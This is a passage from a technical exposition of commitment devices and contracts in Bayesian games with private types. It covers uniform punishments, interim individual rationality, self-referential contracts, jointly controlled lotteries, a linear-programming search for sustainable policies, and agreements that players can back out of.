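The difficulty disappears if the punishers have a uniform punishment, meaning a single strategy τ that holds every type to its own ex post level. Under private values, it must satisfy

u_i(t_i, a_i, τ) ≤ v_i(t_i) for every type t_i and every action a_i.

The two-type coordination game has a uniform punishment, unlike the game with types A and B. Player 2 can hold type n of player 1 to its minmax payoff of 3/4 by playing c with probability 1/4. The same punishment is as harsh as any other for type g, which gets 3 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 can likewise punish player 2 by playing c with probability 3/4. Neither player needs to know the other's type to impose the harshest possible punishment.

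A public good game that Forges and Salomon study has a uniform punishment for a different reason. Two members of a university department each decide whether to attend a committee meeting. If at least one attends, the department's interests are defended, which is worth 1 to each member. A member who stays away also keeps their time, whose value θ only they know. If the other member stays away, attending is worth 1 and staying away is worth θ. A member can therefore get the larger of 1 and θ whatever the other does. Staying away holds them to exactly that, so it is the harshest punishment whatever θ is, and the punisher doesn't need to know θ. For example, it holds a member whose time is worth 0.5 to a payoff of 1, and a member whose time is worth 3 to a payoff of 3.

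Forges and Salomon state as a lemma that, in games with independent private values, every INTIR payoff is also ex post individually rational, and that the converse holds if uniform punishments exist. The first part holds because punishers who know the deviator's type can punish at least as hard as those who don't. For the converse, suppose a target payoff gives every type at least v_i(t_i). A uniform punishment gives no type more than v_i(t_i), so it deters all types at once.

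With a uniform punishment, each type's cut-off is its own minmax payoff. In the coordination game, the efficient target policy gives type n an expected payoff of 1 + p and type g its minmax payoff of 3. It therefore passes INTIR for every p, and only the IC condition restricts it. The less efficient policies that restore truth-telling above p = 1/2 also pass INTIR, because type n still expects more than 1 and type g still gets 3.

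Forges and Salomon report that uniform punishments exist in several economic applications, including auctions and oligopoly. In an auction, for instance, rivals may be able to bid so high that no type of bidder could profit from winning. Uniform punishments can also guarantee that an agreement exists. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* considers agreements in which one informed player sends a signal and both players must then approve the outcome. Some games have no such agreement, but one always exists if the uninformed player has a uniform punishment against the informed one.

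### What a deviator can learn from the punisher's device

Punishers may have hidden types too, and a deviator may benefit from knowing them. Suppose the punisher's type is left or right, with equal probability. The deviator guesses the type and gets 2 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

If the deviator knows nothing about the punisher's type, either guess is worth 1 on average. But if the two types of punisher submit different devices, the deviator can submit a device that guesses left against the left type's device and right against the right type's. The deviator doesn't have to see the punisher's device before choosing its own, because its own device reads the punisher's. The deviator then guesses correctly every time and gets 2.

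A target that gives this player 1.5 is therefore sustainable if the punisher's type stays hidden and unsustainable if the deviator's device can read it. The two cases differ in the order of the maximum and the expectation:

- If the type is hidden, the deviator gets max over a of E[u(a, t)] = 1.
- If the type is readable, the deviator gets E[max over a of u(a, t)] = 2.

The expectation of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expectation, because a player that can see the type can ignore it. INTIR uses the maximum of the expectation, so it is the right test only if a deviator learns nothing useful about the punishers' types before its action is fixed.

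This can conflict with what the target policy requires. If the policy makes one player's action depend on another's type and there is no separate channel, the first player's device has to infer that type from the other player's choice of device. A deviator's device can then infer it the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that when the agents are software, a counterpart might even read an agent's private information directly from its source code.

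The coordination game doesn't have this problem. The only type that affects a player's payoff is its own, and a punisher mixes c and d with the same probabilities whatever its type. Reading the punisher's type therefore doesn't help the deviator choose an action.

### Contracts that refer to one another

Peters and Szentes (*Econometrica*, 2012) determined which outcomes players can sustain when they can all read each other's commitments. One of their motivating examples is a Pennsylvania tax law that exempts people who work in the state but live in another, if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal law would be one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws, so its definition refers to itself.

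To make such definitions precise, Peters and Szentes require contracts to be finite texts in a formal language that can express arithmetic. Each text has its own number, called its Gödel code. A contract takes the Gödel codes of the players' contracts as input and returns a set of actions. The players submit their contracts simultaneously, see what the others submitted, and then each choose an action from the set their own contract returned.

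A contract can't refer to itself by including its own code number, because inserting the number changes the text and therefore the code. Peters and Szentes get around this with a template that has a blank, x. In a prisoner's dilemma, the template reads roughly as follows: cooperate if the other contract is the text produced by taking text number x and filling its blank with x, and otherwise defect. If a player fills the blank with the template's own code number, the text described is the completed contract itself. Two players who both submit this contract will cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it faces defection.

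The method extends to hidden types by giving each type its own contract. In one of their examples, an informed player has two equally likely types, and the other player has no private information. The players want to coordinate on one pair of actions for the first type and another pair for the second. Both of the informed player's contracts check for the code of the uninformed player's contract, which lists both of their codes and selects the matching action for each. If the uninformed player deviates, each type of the informed player has an action that holds the deviator's payoff to 0 whatever the deviator does, so the deviator gains nothing from reading the type.

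### Which outcomes these contracts can sustain

Peters and Szentes fully characterise the outcomes that are possible in pure-strategy equilibria, in which no type randomises over the contracts it submits. The other players can tell two types apart exactly when those types submit different contracts. An outcome is sustainable if and only if the players can find commitments and punishments that satisfy two conditions.

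The imitation condition requires that no type can gain by submitting another type's contract and then choosing its best action from those the contract allows. This is slightly stricter than IC when the contract leaves a choice of actions, because an impostor can choose differently from the type it imitates.

The condition on open deviations requires that no type can gain by submitting an unexpected contract, even one that bases the type's action on what the other players' contracts reveal. The deviator's payoff is then the expectation of a maximum, as in the readable version of the guessing game.

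Contracts would punish more effectively if they could respond to the exact deviation. In the game with types A and B, a punisher that saw the deviator's action could hold both types to 0 by answering a with l and b with r. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a player may decline to commit and that no device can detect what it then does. Peters and Szentes prove a similar result from the structure of their language. Whatever contracts the others submit, there is one fixed response that a deviator can obtain while committing itself to anything or to nothing.

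Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no such response exists. Then for every response that the others' contracts could make, there is some commitment that the deviator cannot combine with it. The deviator could now write a contract that determines how the others respond to it, finds a commitment that is supposedly incompatible with this response, and makes that commitment. The response and the commitment would then occur together after all. (The others may still have some choice of action within the limits of their response, and they can adapt that choice to the deviation.)

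### Why a central designer can do more

Peters and Szentes compare their contracts with a central mechanism designer who, like Myerson's mediator, works from confidential reports. They show with an example that the designer can sustain more than the contracts can. An informed player is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability and chooses a1 or a2, and an uninformed player chooses b1 or b2. The table gives the informed player's payoff first.

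| | Type 1, b1 | Type 1, b2 | Type 2, b1 | Type 2, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| a2 | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The target is (a1, b1) for type 1 and (a2, b2) for type 2, which always gives both players 3. The informed player has no reason to misreport its type, since that would reduce its payoff to 2. If the uninformed player refuses to take part, the designer can have both players play the game's ordinary equilibrium, in which each tosses a fair coin. The uninformed player's expected payoff would then be 2.5, so it prefers to take part.

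Public contracts cannot sustain the target. The target requires the uninformed player to play b1 against type 1 and b2 against type 2, so the two types must submit different contracts. But the uninformed player can then submit a contract that leaves its own actions open, see which type it faces, and choose its best reply. Suppose type 1 punishes it by playing a1 with probability π. The uninformed player gets 4 − π from b1 and 5π − 1 from b2. The larger of these is smallest when π = 5/6, where both equal 19/6, or about 3.17. The case of type 2 is symmetric, so the deviator gets more than the target's 3 under any punishment.

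We can use the same payoffs to see how much the punisher loses when its type becomes readable.

| Informed player's punishment | Uninformed player's best payoff if it can't read the type | Its best payoff if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin between a1 and a2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| a2 if type 1, a1 if type 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| a1 with probability 5/6 if type 1 and 1/6 if type 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The second punishment is the harshest possible against a player that can't read the type, but the weakest of the three against a player that can. Each of the deviator's actions is very good against one type and very bad against the other, so the punishment works only if the deviator doesn't know which type it faces. The third punishment makes the deviator indifferent between b1 and b2 against each type, so it gains nothing from reading the type. However, this punishment is too mild to support a target of 3.

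The informed player could hide its type by submitting the same contract for both types. The uninformed player could not then match its action to the type, which the target requires it to do.

### When the gap closes

Peters and Szentes prove in their 2009 working paper that, under independent private values, contracts can sustain everything a central designer can. If the designer's punishment depends on the punishers' types, the players can replace it with a lottery that they use whatever their types are. The lottery produces each combination of punishing actions with the same probability as the original punishment does on average. A deviator with private values cares only about the actions it faces, and independence ensures that every type of deviator has the same beliefs about the punishers' types, so one lottery reproduces the original threat for every type. Since the lottery doesn't vary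 with the punishers' types, the deviator no longer gains from reading them.

Private values are sufficient for this step but not always necessary. Peters and Szentes mention trading problems in which a player is worse off excluded from trade than trading, whatever it learns about the other players. The threat of exclusion then works even against a player that can read everyone's type.

According to Forges and Salomon, the published version uses an assumption that is exactly uniform punishment when values are private and independent and players may randomise. The working paper's theorem doesn't require uniform punishments, so it applies even to the game with types A and B, where none exists. Neither the designer nor the contracts can sustain (0.5, 0.5) in that game, so there is no gap between what they can achieve, although both achieve less than the ex post levels suggest.

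### Do these contracts disclose types unconditionally?

DiGiovanni and Clifton explain why fewer payoffs are sustainable with Peters and Szentes's devices than in Forges's model or their own. The devices can disclose their owners' types and punish players that do not disclose, but they "disclose unconditionally", which leaves a punisher exploitable.

The explanation is right about the mechanism. In the example above, the informed player's contract reveals the player's type to every other contract, including a deviator's, and the deviator uses this to get more than it would under the target. The comparison with Forges is also sound in general. Forges characterises the equilibrium payoffs as those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational (INTIR). The designer's participation condition in Peters and Szentes has the same form as INTIR, with the maximum outside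 the expectation.

But nothing in Peters and Szentes's model verifies the types that contracts "disclose". The other players infer a player's type from the choice of contract, and a player can mislead them by submitting another type's contract, so the characterisation needs an incentive compatibility (IC) condition to deter imitation. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a disclosed type is always the true one, so they can drop the IC condition.

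"Unconditionally" also needs qualification. A player in Peters and Szentes's model can keep its type hidden if several of its types submit the same contract, but it can't reveal its type only to players that keep to the agreement, because everyone sees the same text. The set of sustainable payoffs equals Forges's under independent private values, so it isn't always smaller.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also credit Peters and Szentes with the criticism that earlier devices cooperate only with the exact devices used in the equilibrium. But the contracts in Peters and Szentes's own proof have the same weakness, because they check for specific code numbers. Their language can express a contract that accepts any text describing the same function, but their equilibrium construction doesn't use one.

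## Building the commitment device and proving it is an equilibrium

A policy that passes both checks can always be sustained. Forges proved that the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium by making conditional commitments at the interim stage are exactly those that are feasible, IC and INTIR. A payoff is feasible if some policy μ produces it, meaning that each type t_i of each player i expects

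x_i(t_i) = Σ q(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(t, μ(t)).

So if a policy fails either check, looking for a better device won't help. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Forges and Serrano, 2011) interprets the same set of payoffs as what players can achieve by signing voluntary, binding agreements once they know their types. *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games* (Peters, 2011) has a closely related if-and-only-if result for players who offer mechanisms that respond to one another.

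The device below is a reconstruction that combines the two-player device of Kalai and colleagues, the type reports that Peters uses, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's restatement of Forges's theorem.

### What each player submits

Suppose two players have in mind a target policy μ and, for each player, a punishment that satisfies INTIR. Call the target and punishments the agreement. Each player can submit either a recognised device, which specifies the agreement and includes a reported type, or a neutral device, which takes whatever action the player has picked and ignores everything else. This table gives the players' resulting actions.

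| Player 1 submits | Player 2 submits | Player 1's action | Player 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, report s_1 | Recognised, report s_2 | Its part of μ(s_1, s_2) | Its part of μ(s_1, s_2) |
| Recognised, report s_1 | Neutral, action a_2 | Punishment against player 2, given s_1 | a_2 |
| Neutral, action a_1 | Recognised, report s_2 | a_1 | Punishment against player 1, given s_2 |
| Neutral, action a_1 | Neutral, action a_2 | a_1 | a_2 |

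If μ(s_1, s_2) is a lottery over pairs of actions, the two devices must use the same draw, so they need a common random signal, a number r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 after both players have submitted. For each pair of reports, the agreement divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each pair of actions, with length equal to that pair's probability. The devices play the pair whose piece contains r.

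In the two-type coordination game, the devices use the signal only if both players report n, in which case both devices play c when r is below 1/2 and d otherwise. For every other pair of reports, the target policy fixes the actions. Against a neutral device, player 1's device plays c with probability 3/4 and player 2's with probability 1/4.

With more than two players, the agreement must also specify whom to punish. Peters's mechanisms punish player j only if j is the one player who failed to submit the expected mechanism. The punishment doesn't depend on what j submitted instead. If two or more players deviate, the other players' mechanisms can do anything, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone.

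### Why no type gains by deviating

Suppose every player except i submits a recognised device with a true report. If type t_i does the same, it expects x_i(t_i). It has two other options.

Type t_i can submit a recognised device with a false report s_i. The devices then play μ(s_i, t_−i), and because μ is incentive compatible, the type's expected payoff is at most x_i(t_i).

It can also submit a neutral device with some action a_i. The others then play their punishment τ(t_−i), and because μ is INTIR, even the best choice of a_i gives at most x_i(t_i).

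Randomising between these options only averages their payoffs, so honest participation is a best response for every type. The devices therefore form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The table gives the payoffs in the coordination game when three players in ten are of type n (p = 0.3).

| | Honest report | False report | Neutral device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type n | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Type g | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |

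Type g is indifferent between taking part and refusing. That is enough for an equilibrium, but even a tiny fee for using a device would make type g refuse.

A player can't both report a false type and choose its own action, because a recognised device fixes the action.

The punishments themselves need not be incentive compatible, even though a punisher's report of its type may affect how its device punishes. As Forges and Serrano explain, players report their types once, with the cooperative agreement in mind. Nobody departs from that agreement in equilibrium, so a player gains nothing by misreporting to get a punishment it prefers.

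### Why no other device can do better

The converse has to cover every commitment game in which players may decline to commit, whatever devices the game allows. Given any equilibrium of such a game, let μ(t) be the distribution of actions it produces when the true types are t. The equilibrium payoffs are feasible because μ produces them. They are also incentive compatible, because a type that gained by being treated as another type could submit that type's device, contradicting equilibrium.

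INTIR holds because each player can decline to commit. Suppose player i submits a neutral device with action a_i while the others keep to their equilibrium strategies, and let τ(t_−i) be the resulting distribution of the others' actions. The others' devices can detect that player i has not committed, but not which action it picked or what its type is, so τ is the same for every a_i and every t_i. Type t_i could therefore secure the payoff from its best action against τ. Since its equilibrium device is a best response, x_i(t_i) must be at least this large, which is the INTIR condition with τ as the punishment.

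The proof requires each player to have at least one way of acting that keeps its choice of action hidden from the others' devices. In DiGiovanni and Clifton, a player can do this by not committing. Peters assumes that every player has an "inscrutable" mechanism, which lets the player select any of its actions with a message that nobody else can distinguish from the player's other messages.

### Who may see the random signal

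The proof that no player gains by deviating assumed that a deviator picks its action without knowing how the punishers' lottery will turn out. This assumption is easy to violate if one public signal drives both the target and the punishments.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a trustworthy public signal, and suggest that players without a third party to supply it could all condition on the same natural source of randomness. They let every device respond to the signal, including a deviator's, and the punishers also use it to randomize their actions. But their proof treats the deviator's action as independent of the punishers' actions. This is valid only if the deviator's device can't use the signal to predict the punishment, or if the punishment isn't randomized.

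In the coordination game, player 2 punishes player 1 by playing c with probability 1/4, which holds type n to a payoff of 0.75. If player 1's device can read the signal, it can match player 2's action every time. Type n then gets 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, or 1.5 on average. The target gives type n only 1.3 at p = 0.3, so type n would deviate.

The designer can fix this by having player 2 always punish with d. Type n then gets 1, which is still below 1.3, whether or not it can predict the punishment. But in games where every pure punishment is too mild, the punishers need a lottery whose outcome the deviator can't predict.

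Kalai and colleagues ran into the same problem in a game between a trend setter and a copier, where the trend setter can punish effectively only by mixing evenly between two styles. Their devices can't randomise, so the player has to draw the punishing action in advance and write it into the device. A rival device that could read this entry could react to the chosen style. They avoid the problem by excluding devices that react to the entry. They also mention the alternative of letting a player choose a device that punishes any rival device that conditions on the player's punishing action.

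### One set of devices for every agreement

The recognised devices described so far have the agreement built in, so a different target would require different devices. Forges also showed that a single "universal, deterministic" commitment game has all the same equilibrium payoffs. For two players, one can build such a game by adding a reported type to Kalai and colleagues' device, which already holds a proposal, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals differ or either is blank, both players take their fallback actions. Otherwise, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum serves as the signal r and selects a pair of actions from μ(s_1, s_2). The game is universal because players can propose any target, and deterministic because their entries fix the actions, so all the randomness comes from how they choose those entries.

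In equilibrium, each player proposes the target, reports its true type, draws its number uniformly, and draws its fallback action from the punishment prescribed for its type. Suppose two players of type n submit 0.62 and 0.71. Their sum is 1.33, so r is 0.33 and both play c. As in the game with known types, neither player can bias r, so a player that misreports its type gains nothing by also choosing its number strategically.

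Game theorists call this procedure a jointly controlled lottery. It replaces the public signal, and the punishment stays hidden because each player draws its fallback action privately. With more players, the punishers need a joint lottery that excludes the deviator. Each device can include a second number for this purpose, and the punishers add up only their own second numbers.

Finitely many numbers are enough if the target's probabilities are fractions with a common denominator. For example, in the repaired policy for p = 0.7, type n yields to type g with probability 7/9. The policy's lotteries use only halves and ninths, so the players can submit whole numbers from 1 to 18 and use the remainder when the sum is divided by 18. For this one agreement, each player needs 2 × 18 × 2 = 72 recognised devices and two neutral ones. With finer probabilities, the time needed to compute the response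 grows only polynomially in the number of digits, according to Kalai and colleagues.

A game that accommodates every target can need many more devices. In the simplest case, with known types and no lotteries, Peters counts k^(n²) reciprocal mechanisms for each of n players with k actions. That is 16 mechanisms per player when two players have two actions each, and about 43 million when four players have three actions each.

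### Which devices the game has to exclude

Forges and Serrano remark that formally stating what players can achieve by binding agreements involves some subtleties, even when nobody has private information. The main one is which devices the players may use.

A deviator's device must not be able to read the other player's number, fallback action or reported type before it responds. If player 1 could read player 2's number and adjust its own, it could make two players of type n play c every time and get 3 instead of 2. Reading the fallback action would let player 1 predict the punishment, and reading the type can also weaken the punishment, as in the guessing game.

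Kalai and colleagues suggest handing over the number in a sealed envelope or using cryptography. Each player could openly submit a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes, and the outcome would depend on whether the two integers have the same number of prime factors. Each player can easily prove how many prime factors their own integer has by revealing them, but the other player can't work this out in advance. The scheme is secure only if nobody else can factor the integers.

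Peters instead divides the submission into two rounds. Players first announce their mechanisms publicly, then privately send each other their type reports and numbers. By the second round, everyone knows whether anyone has deviated from the agreement, so the punishers can withhold their types from the deviator. This helps only if they can still report to each other without the deviator's mechanism receiving those reports.

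The game can allow some unfamiliar devices. Suppose somebody adds one that can detect whether its opponent's device is recognised but can't read that device's hidden entries. Against a recognised device, it always takes the same action or uses a lottery that doesn't depend on those entries. Its owner could do equally well with a neutral device, so the original equilibrium still holds.

### Computing the best sustainable policy

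The theorem turns the search for a good agreement into a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities in the target and in the punishments, and they can be solved for together because no constraint multiplies one by the other. In each INTIR inequality, the payoff from taking part depends only on the target and the payoff from deviating only on the punishment.

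In the coordination game, the target consists of 16 probabilities, one for each of the four action combinations under each of the four type combinations. For example, μ_ng(cd) is the probability that player 1 plays c and player 2 plays d when player 1 reports n and player 2 reports g. The punishments add two unknowns, the probability y_1 that player 2 plays c when punishing player 1 and the probability y_2 that player 1 plays c when punishing player 2.

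All 18 unknowns must lie between 0 and 1, and the four target probabilities for each pair of reports must add up to 1. The expected payoffs from honesty, using the payoffs that Forges and Salomon give, are

X_1n = p[3μ_nn(cc) + μ_nn(dd)] + (1 − p)[3μ_ng(cc) + μ_ng(dd)]

X_1g = 1 + 2p[μ_gn(cc) + μ_gn(cd)] + 2(1 − p)[μ_gg(cc) + μ_gg(cd)]

X_2n = p[μ_nn(cc) + 3μ_nn(dd)] + (1 − p)[μ_gn(cc) + 3μ_gn(dd)]

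X_2g = 1 + 2p[μ_ng(cd) + μ_ng(dd)] + 2(1 − p)[μ_gg(cd) + μ_gg(dd)].

The formulas for type g are simpler because type g gets 1 plus a further 2 whenever it plays its favourite action. The four IC constraints compare these payoffs with the payoffs from lying:

X_1n ≥ p[3μ_gn(cc) + μ_gn(dd)] + (1 − p)[3μ_gg(cc) + μ_gg(dd)]

X_1g ≥ 1 + 2p[μ_nn(cc) + μ_nn(cd)] + 2(1 − p)[μ_ng(cc) + μ_ng(cd)]

X_2n ≥ p[μ_ng(cc) + 3μ_ng(dd)] + (1 − p)[μ_gg(cc) + 3μ_gg(dd)]

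X_2g ≥ 1 + 2p[μ_nn(cd) + μ_nn(dd)] + 2(1 − p)[μ_gn(cd) + μ_gn(dd)].

INTIR requires one inequality for each type and each action the deviator could take:

- for player 1, X_1n ≥ 3y_1, X_1n ≥ 1 − y_1 and X_1g ≥ 3
- for player 2, X_2n ≥ y_2, X_2n ≥ 3(1 − y_2) and X_2g ≥ 3.

(Type g's other action gives it only 1, so that inequality adds nothing.)

The designer still has to choose what to maximise. Type g gets exactly 3 under every policy that passes, so a natural choice is X_1n + X_2n. At p = 0.3 the maximum is 2.6, which the original target achieves by giving 1.3 to each player of type n. At p = 0.7 the maximum is about 3.27, or 1.63 each, which the repaired policy achieves.

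But a solver may return a different policy with the same total. At p = 0.7, one such policy selects (c, c) about 88% of the time when two players of type n meet. When type n meets type g, a type-n player 2 always yields, but a type-n player 1 yields only five times in nine. The expected payoff for type n is then 2.1 as player 1 and about 1.17 as player 2. A designer who wants to treat the players alike must add the constraint X_1n = X_2n.

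The solution also shows how much each constraint lowers the achievable payoff. Forges and Serrano note that the dual of the linear program, which assigns a multiplier to every constraint, helps to characterise the efficient policies. At p = 0.7, reducing both players' gain from lying by 0.1 would let the designer raise type n's payoff by about 0.017. Under the original target, type n gains 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4 by posing as type g. Removing that whole gain would therefore let the designer raise type n's payoff by about 0.067, from 1.63 to 1.7. Verifying types would not be worthwhile if it used up more than that per player of type n.

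The linear program always has a solution when the base game is finite. Forges and Salomon point out that every Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the base game satisfies all the conditions. The other players' equilibrium strategies serve as the punishment, since no type can gain by departing from its own strategy while they keep to theirs.

Size is a more serious limitation. With ten players who each have two types and two actions, the target alone contains 2^20 (about a million) probabilities. The program stays linear because the target can correlate the players' actions freely. If each player had to randomise independently, the probability of a combination of actions would be a product of unknowns. Correlation makes a similar difference when a single leader commits before the others act. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld,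 2024) reports several NP-hardness results for that setting, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But if the leader can also commit to sending signals based on its action, the best commitment can be computed efficiently for any number of players.

### Mistakes that break the construction

**Recognising only exact copies.** A device that cooperates only with an identical device works for the prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs. When types are private, it can fail even if everybody is honest, because an honest type n and an honest type g submit different reports. In the coordination game at p = 0.7, such devices would punish each other in 42% of meetings. The recognition test must therefore ignore the report, the number and the fallback action, and compare only the agreements. Even then, the punishments start if two players write the same agreement in trivially different ways.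 Two players of type n would then get 0.75 each instead of 2. Type g would get 2.5 instead of 3, because punishing sometimes requires it to play the action it dislikes.

**Choosing the punishment for one type.** It is easy to make this mistake in the linear program by giving each of the deviator's types its own punishment variables. In the game with types A and B, the solver would then use l against type A and r against type B, and accept a target of 0.5 for each, which is unsustainable. The punishment variables may depend on the punishers' types but not on the deviator's.

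**Leaving out the option to stay uncommitted** can make an agreement an equilibrium even though a player would do better by refusing it. Suppose the coordination game offered only recognised devices, and the agreement told both players to play d whatever they reported. This would be an equilibrium, because lying would change nothing. But player 1 of type g would get 1, when it could get 3 by refusing and playing c. A simulation that tests an agreement should therefore include a neutral device for every action, and the other devices should respond to all of these neutral devices in the same way.

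## When a player can refuse, or back out after learning something

The devices built so far bind every player before it learns anything about the others, and they carry out their punishments even when doing so hurts their owners. Many real agreements have neither feature. Two companies discussing a merger usually inspect each other's accounts before they sign. If one then backs out, the other will do whatever is best for itself, even if another response would hurt the first company more.

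### Lying first and leaving later

Suppose the players report their types, learn each other's reports, and only then decide whether to carry out the agreed actions. Forges and Salomon found the condition for this case by studying a game that the same players repeat forever and in which they care only about their long-run average payoff. Nothing binds the players in such a game, so a player can announce a false type at the start, hear what the others announce, and abandon the agreed actions in any later round, after which the others punish that player forever.

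Assume independent private values and a uniform punishment against each player, which holds every type t_i to its minmax payoff v_i(t_i) at once. The equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are then exactly those of the policies μ that satisfy, for every player i and every pair of types t_i and s_i,

Σ q(t_−i) · u_i(t_i, μ(t_i, t_−i)) ≥ Σ q(t_−i) · max{u_i(t_i, μ(s_i, t_−i)), v_i(t_i)}.

The left side is the payoff from reporting honestly. The right side is the payoff from reporting s_i, learning the others' types, and then in each case either playing along with the lie or leaving and getting the minmax payoff, whichever gives the higher payoff. Under the IC condition, a player who lies must always play along with the lie.

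The condition also limits what an agreement can require of honest players. Setting s_i equal to t_i shows that μ must give each type at least its minmax payoff against every combination of the others' types. A player may accept a bad deal against one partner in return for a good deal against another if it can no longer leave, but otherwise it will take only the good deal.

Forges and Salomon prove that every equilibrium of the repeated game has the same payoffs as one in which everybody announces a type at the start, so assuming such announcements rules out no equilibrium payoffs. The players' beliefs about each other eventually settle. From then on, a player can be treated as if it knew the others' types, since its payoff depends only on its own type and on the actions. Because only the long-run average payoff counts, information that would take many rounds to come out can come out in the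 first round instead.

### The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/5

In the two-type coordination game, type n risks a clash when it poses as type g, because a partner that is really type g won't give way. The right to back out lets type n avoid that clash. It poses as type g, and if its partner turns out to be type g, it drops the agreement and secures 3/4. These are the payoffs for player 1 of type n at p = 0.3.

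| | Partner is n (probability 0.3) | Partner is g (probability 0.7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Poses as g and stays | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Poses as g, leaves if the partner is g | 3 | 0.75 | 1.425 |

For general p, honesty is at least as good as lying and leaving when

1 + p ≥ 3p + (3/4)(1 − p),

that is, when p is at most 1/5. Players whose devices bind them can sustain the same policy up to p = 1/2.

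Above p = 1/2, bound players could restore truth-telling by having type n yield less often to type g. That remedy fails here, as a short calculation from Forges and Salomon's condition shows. Let y_1 and y_2 be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 yield when they are of type n and their partner is of type g. Each must be at least 3/4, or an honest type n would leave. Two players of type n can get at most 4 between them, so adding the two players' conditions gives

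4p + (1 − p)(y_1 + y_2) ≥ 3p(y_1 + y_2) + 1.5(1 − p).

Both sides are linear in y_1 + y_2, which lies between 1.5 and 2, so we only need to check the two ends. At 2 the inequality requires p ≤ 1/5. At 1.5 it requires 4p ≥ 4.5p, which is false for every positive p. So if type n is equally common for both players and p is above 1/5, no policy at all survives the right to back out. (Unequal probabilities leave more room. Koren found a policy favouring player 2 that works if player 2 is of type n at most one time in six, however common type n is for player 1.)

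### A public good that nobody can agree to provide

Forges and Salomon show that this failure occurs not only in the coordination game, where type g accepts nothing less than its best possible payoff, but also in the game about attending a committee meeting. Each member's attendance is worth 1 to both members, and a member who stays away keeps time worth ω (below 1) to a normal type and z (above 2) to a greedy type. If z is large and both members are very likely to be normal, the repeated game has no equilibrium.

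The proof starts with a normal member who meets a greedy one. The greedy member can always secure z by staying away, and the normal member can secure 1 by attending. If z is large, both can get at least that much only if the normal member attends almost every time. A normal member who pretends to be greedy therefore gets nearly 1 + ω when its partner is normal. If the partner is greedy, the pretender stops pretending, attends, and gets 1, about what it would have got by being honest.

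To deter this lie, the agreement must give each of two normal members nearly 1 + ω when they meet. But one of them has to attend, so together they can get at most 2 + ω. With ω = 0.5, they would need nearly 1.5 each, or nearly 3 in total, but they can get at most 2.5.

Commitment devices can always sustain at least one outcome in this game, because any equilibrium of the one-shot game satisfies IC and INTIR. In one such equilibrium, player 1 attends if it is normal and player 2 never attends. Devices can't sustain this outcome once players can back out, because a normal player 2 that learns player 1 is greedy will attend, which gives a normal player 1 a reason to pose as greedy.

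The result depends on both players having private information and being infinitely patient. If they value earlier rounds even slightly more than later ones, an equilibrium always exists. Forges and Salomon construct some equilibria that work like a war of attrition. Two normal players both stay away at first, and each gives in at a random time, hoping the other will give in sooner. Real committee members are never infinitely patient, so a right to back out is more likely to cause delay than to prevent an equilibrium.

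Late information can also help the punishers if they have no uniform punishment. In another of Forges and Salomon's examples, type h gets 1 from playing top against left and 2 from playing top against right. Type l gets 2 from playing bottom against left and 1 from playing bottom against right. Each type's other action gives it at most 0. Under any single lottery between left and right, the two types' best payoffs sum to 3, so a one-shot device can't hold both to 1. In repeated play, a deviator's actions reveal its type. The punisher can answer top with left and bottom with right, which holds both types to 1.

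### Signing only after the talking is done

Many negotiations lie between these extremes. The parties talk, someone drafts a contract based on what they said, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) departs from earlier models of contracts by having no mediator handle the messages and by letting players reject the contract after exchanging information. Both players must therefore prefer signing to refusing, given what they believe after the informed player's signal. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* calls this requirement posterior individual rationality.

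*Sender-Receiver Games with Cooperation* (Forges and Horst, 2017) gives an example in which no contract meets this requirement. An expert knows which of two states the market is in, and an investor doesn't. Each bets on a state. The investor gets 4 if its bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expert gets 0 if its bet is wrong. If its bet is right, it gets 1 when the investor is also right and 4 when the investor is wrong. The expert speaks, and the investor then proposes a pair of bets, which the expert can reject.

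Suppose the expert sends some message in both states. The proposal that follows must be the same in both, so the expert's payoffs in the two states add up to at most 4. If the expert refuses and bets on the true state, they add up to 5, because any bet by the investor is right in one state and wrong in the other. So the expert refuses in at least one state. Now suppose the messages reveal the state. The investor insists on a correct bet, so the expert gets at most 1 in each state and does better by refusing in at least one of them, if necessary after sending the wrong message.

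If the states are equally likely, a commitment device could sustain an agreement here in which the expert bets correctly and the investor tosses a coin, giving the expert 2.5 and the investor 2. This agreement satisfies both IC and INTIR, but the investor's freedom to choose after listening rules it out, because an investor who has just learned the state won't toss a coin. Forges and Horst prove that in their model it makes no difference whether the expert has to accept before or after speaking.

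They also prove that an agreement always exists if the investor has a uniform punishment that would be its best choice under some belief about the state. To reach an agreement, the expert must sometimes reveal only part of what it knows. In one of their examples, an agreement is possible if the expert's messages move the investor's belief from 50% to either 20% or 80%, but not if the expert stays silent or reveals everything. The expert's payoff rises from 0 to about 6.7 in either state, and the investor's from 7 to 8.

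*Strategic information transmission with sender's approval* (2020) shows that an equilibrium may not exist when an informed player has an outside option and can reject the other side's proposal. If there are two types, there is always an equilibrium in which the messages sort the types into groups, but the paper constructs a game with three types that has no equilibrium, even a randomised one.

### Contracts that some types have to reject

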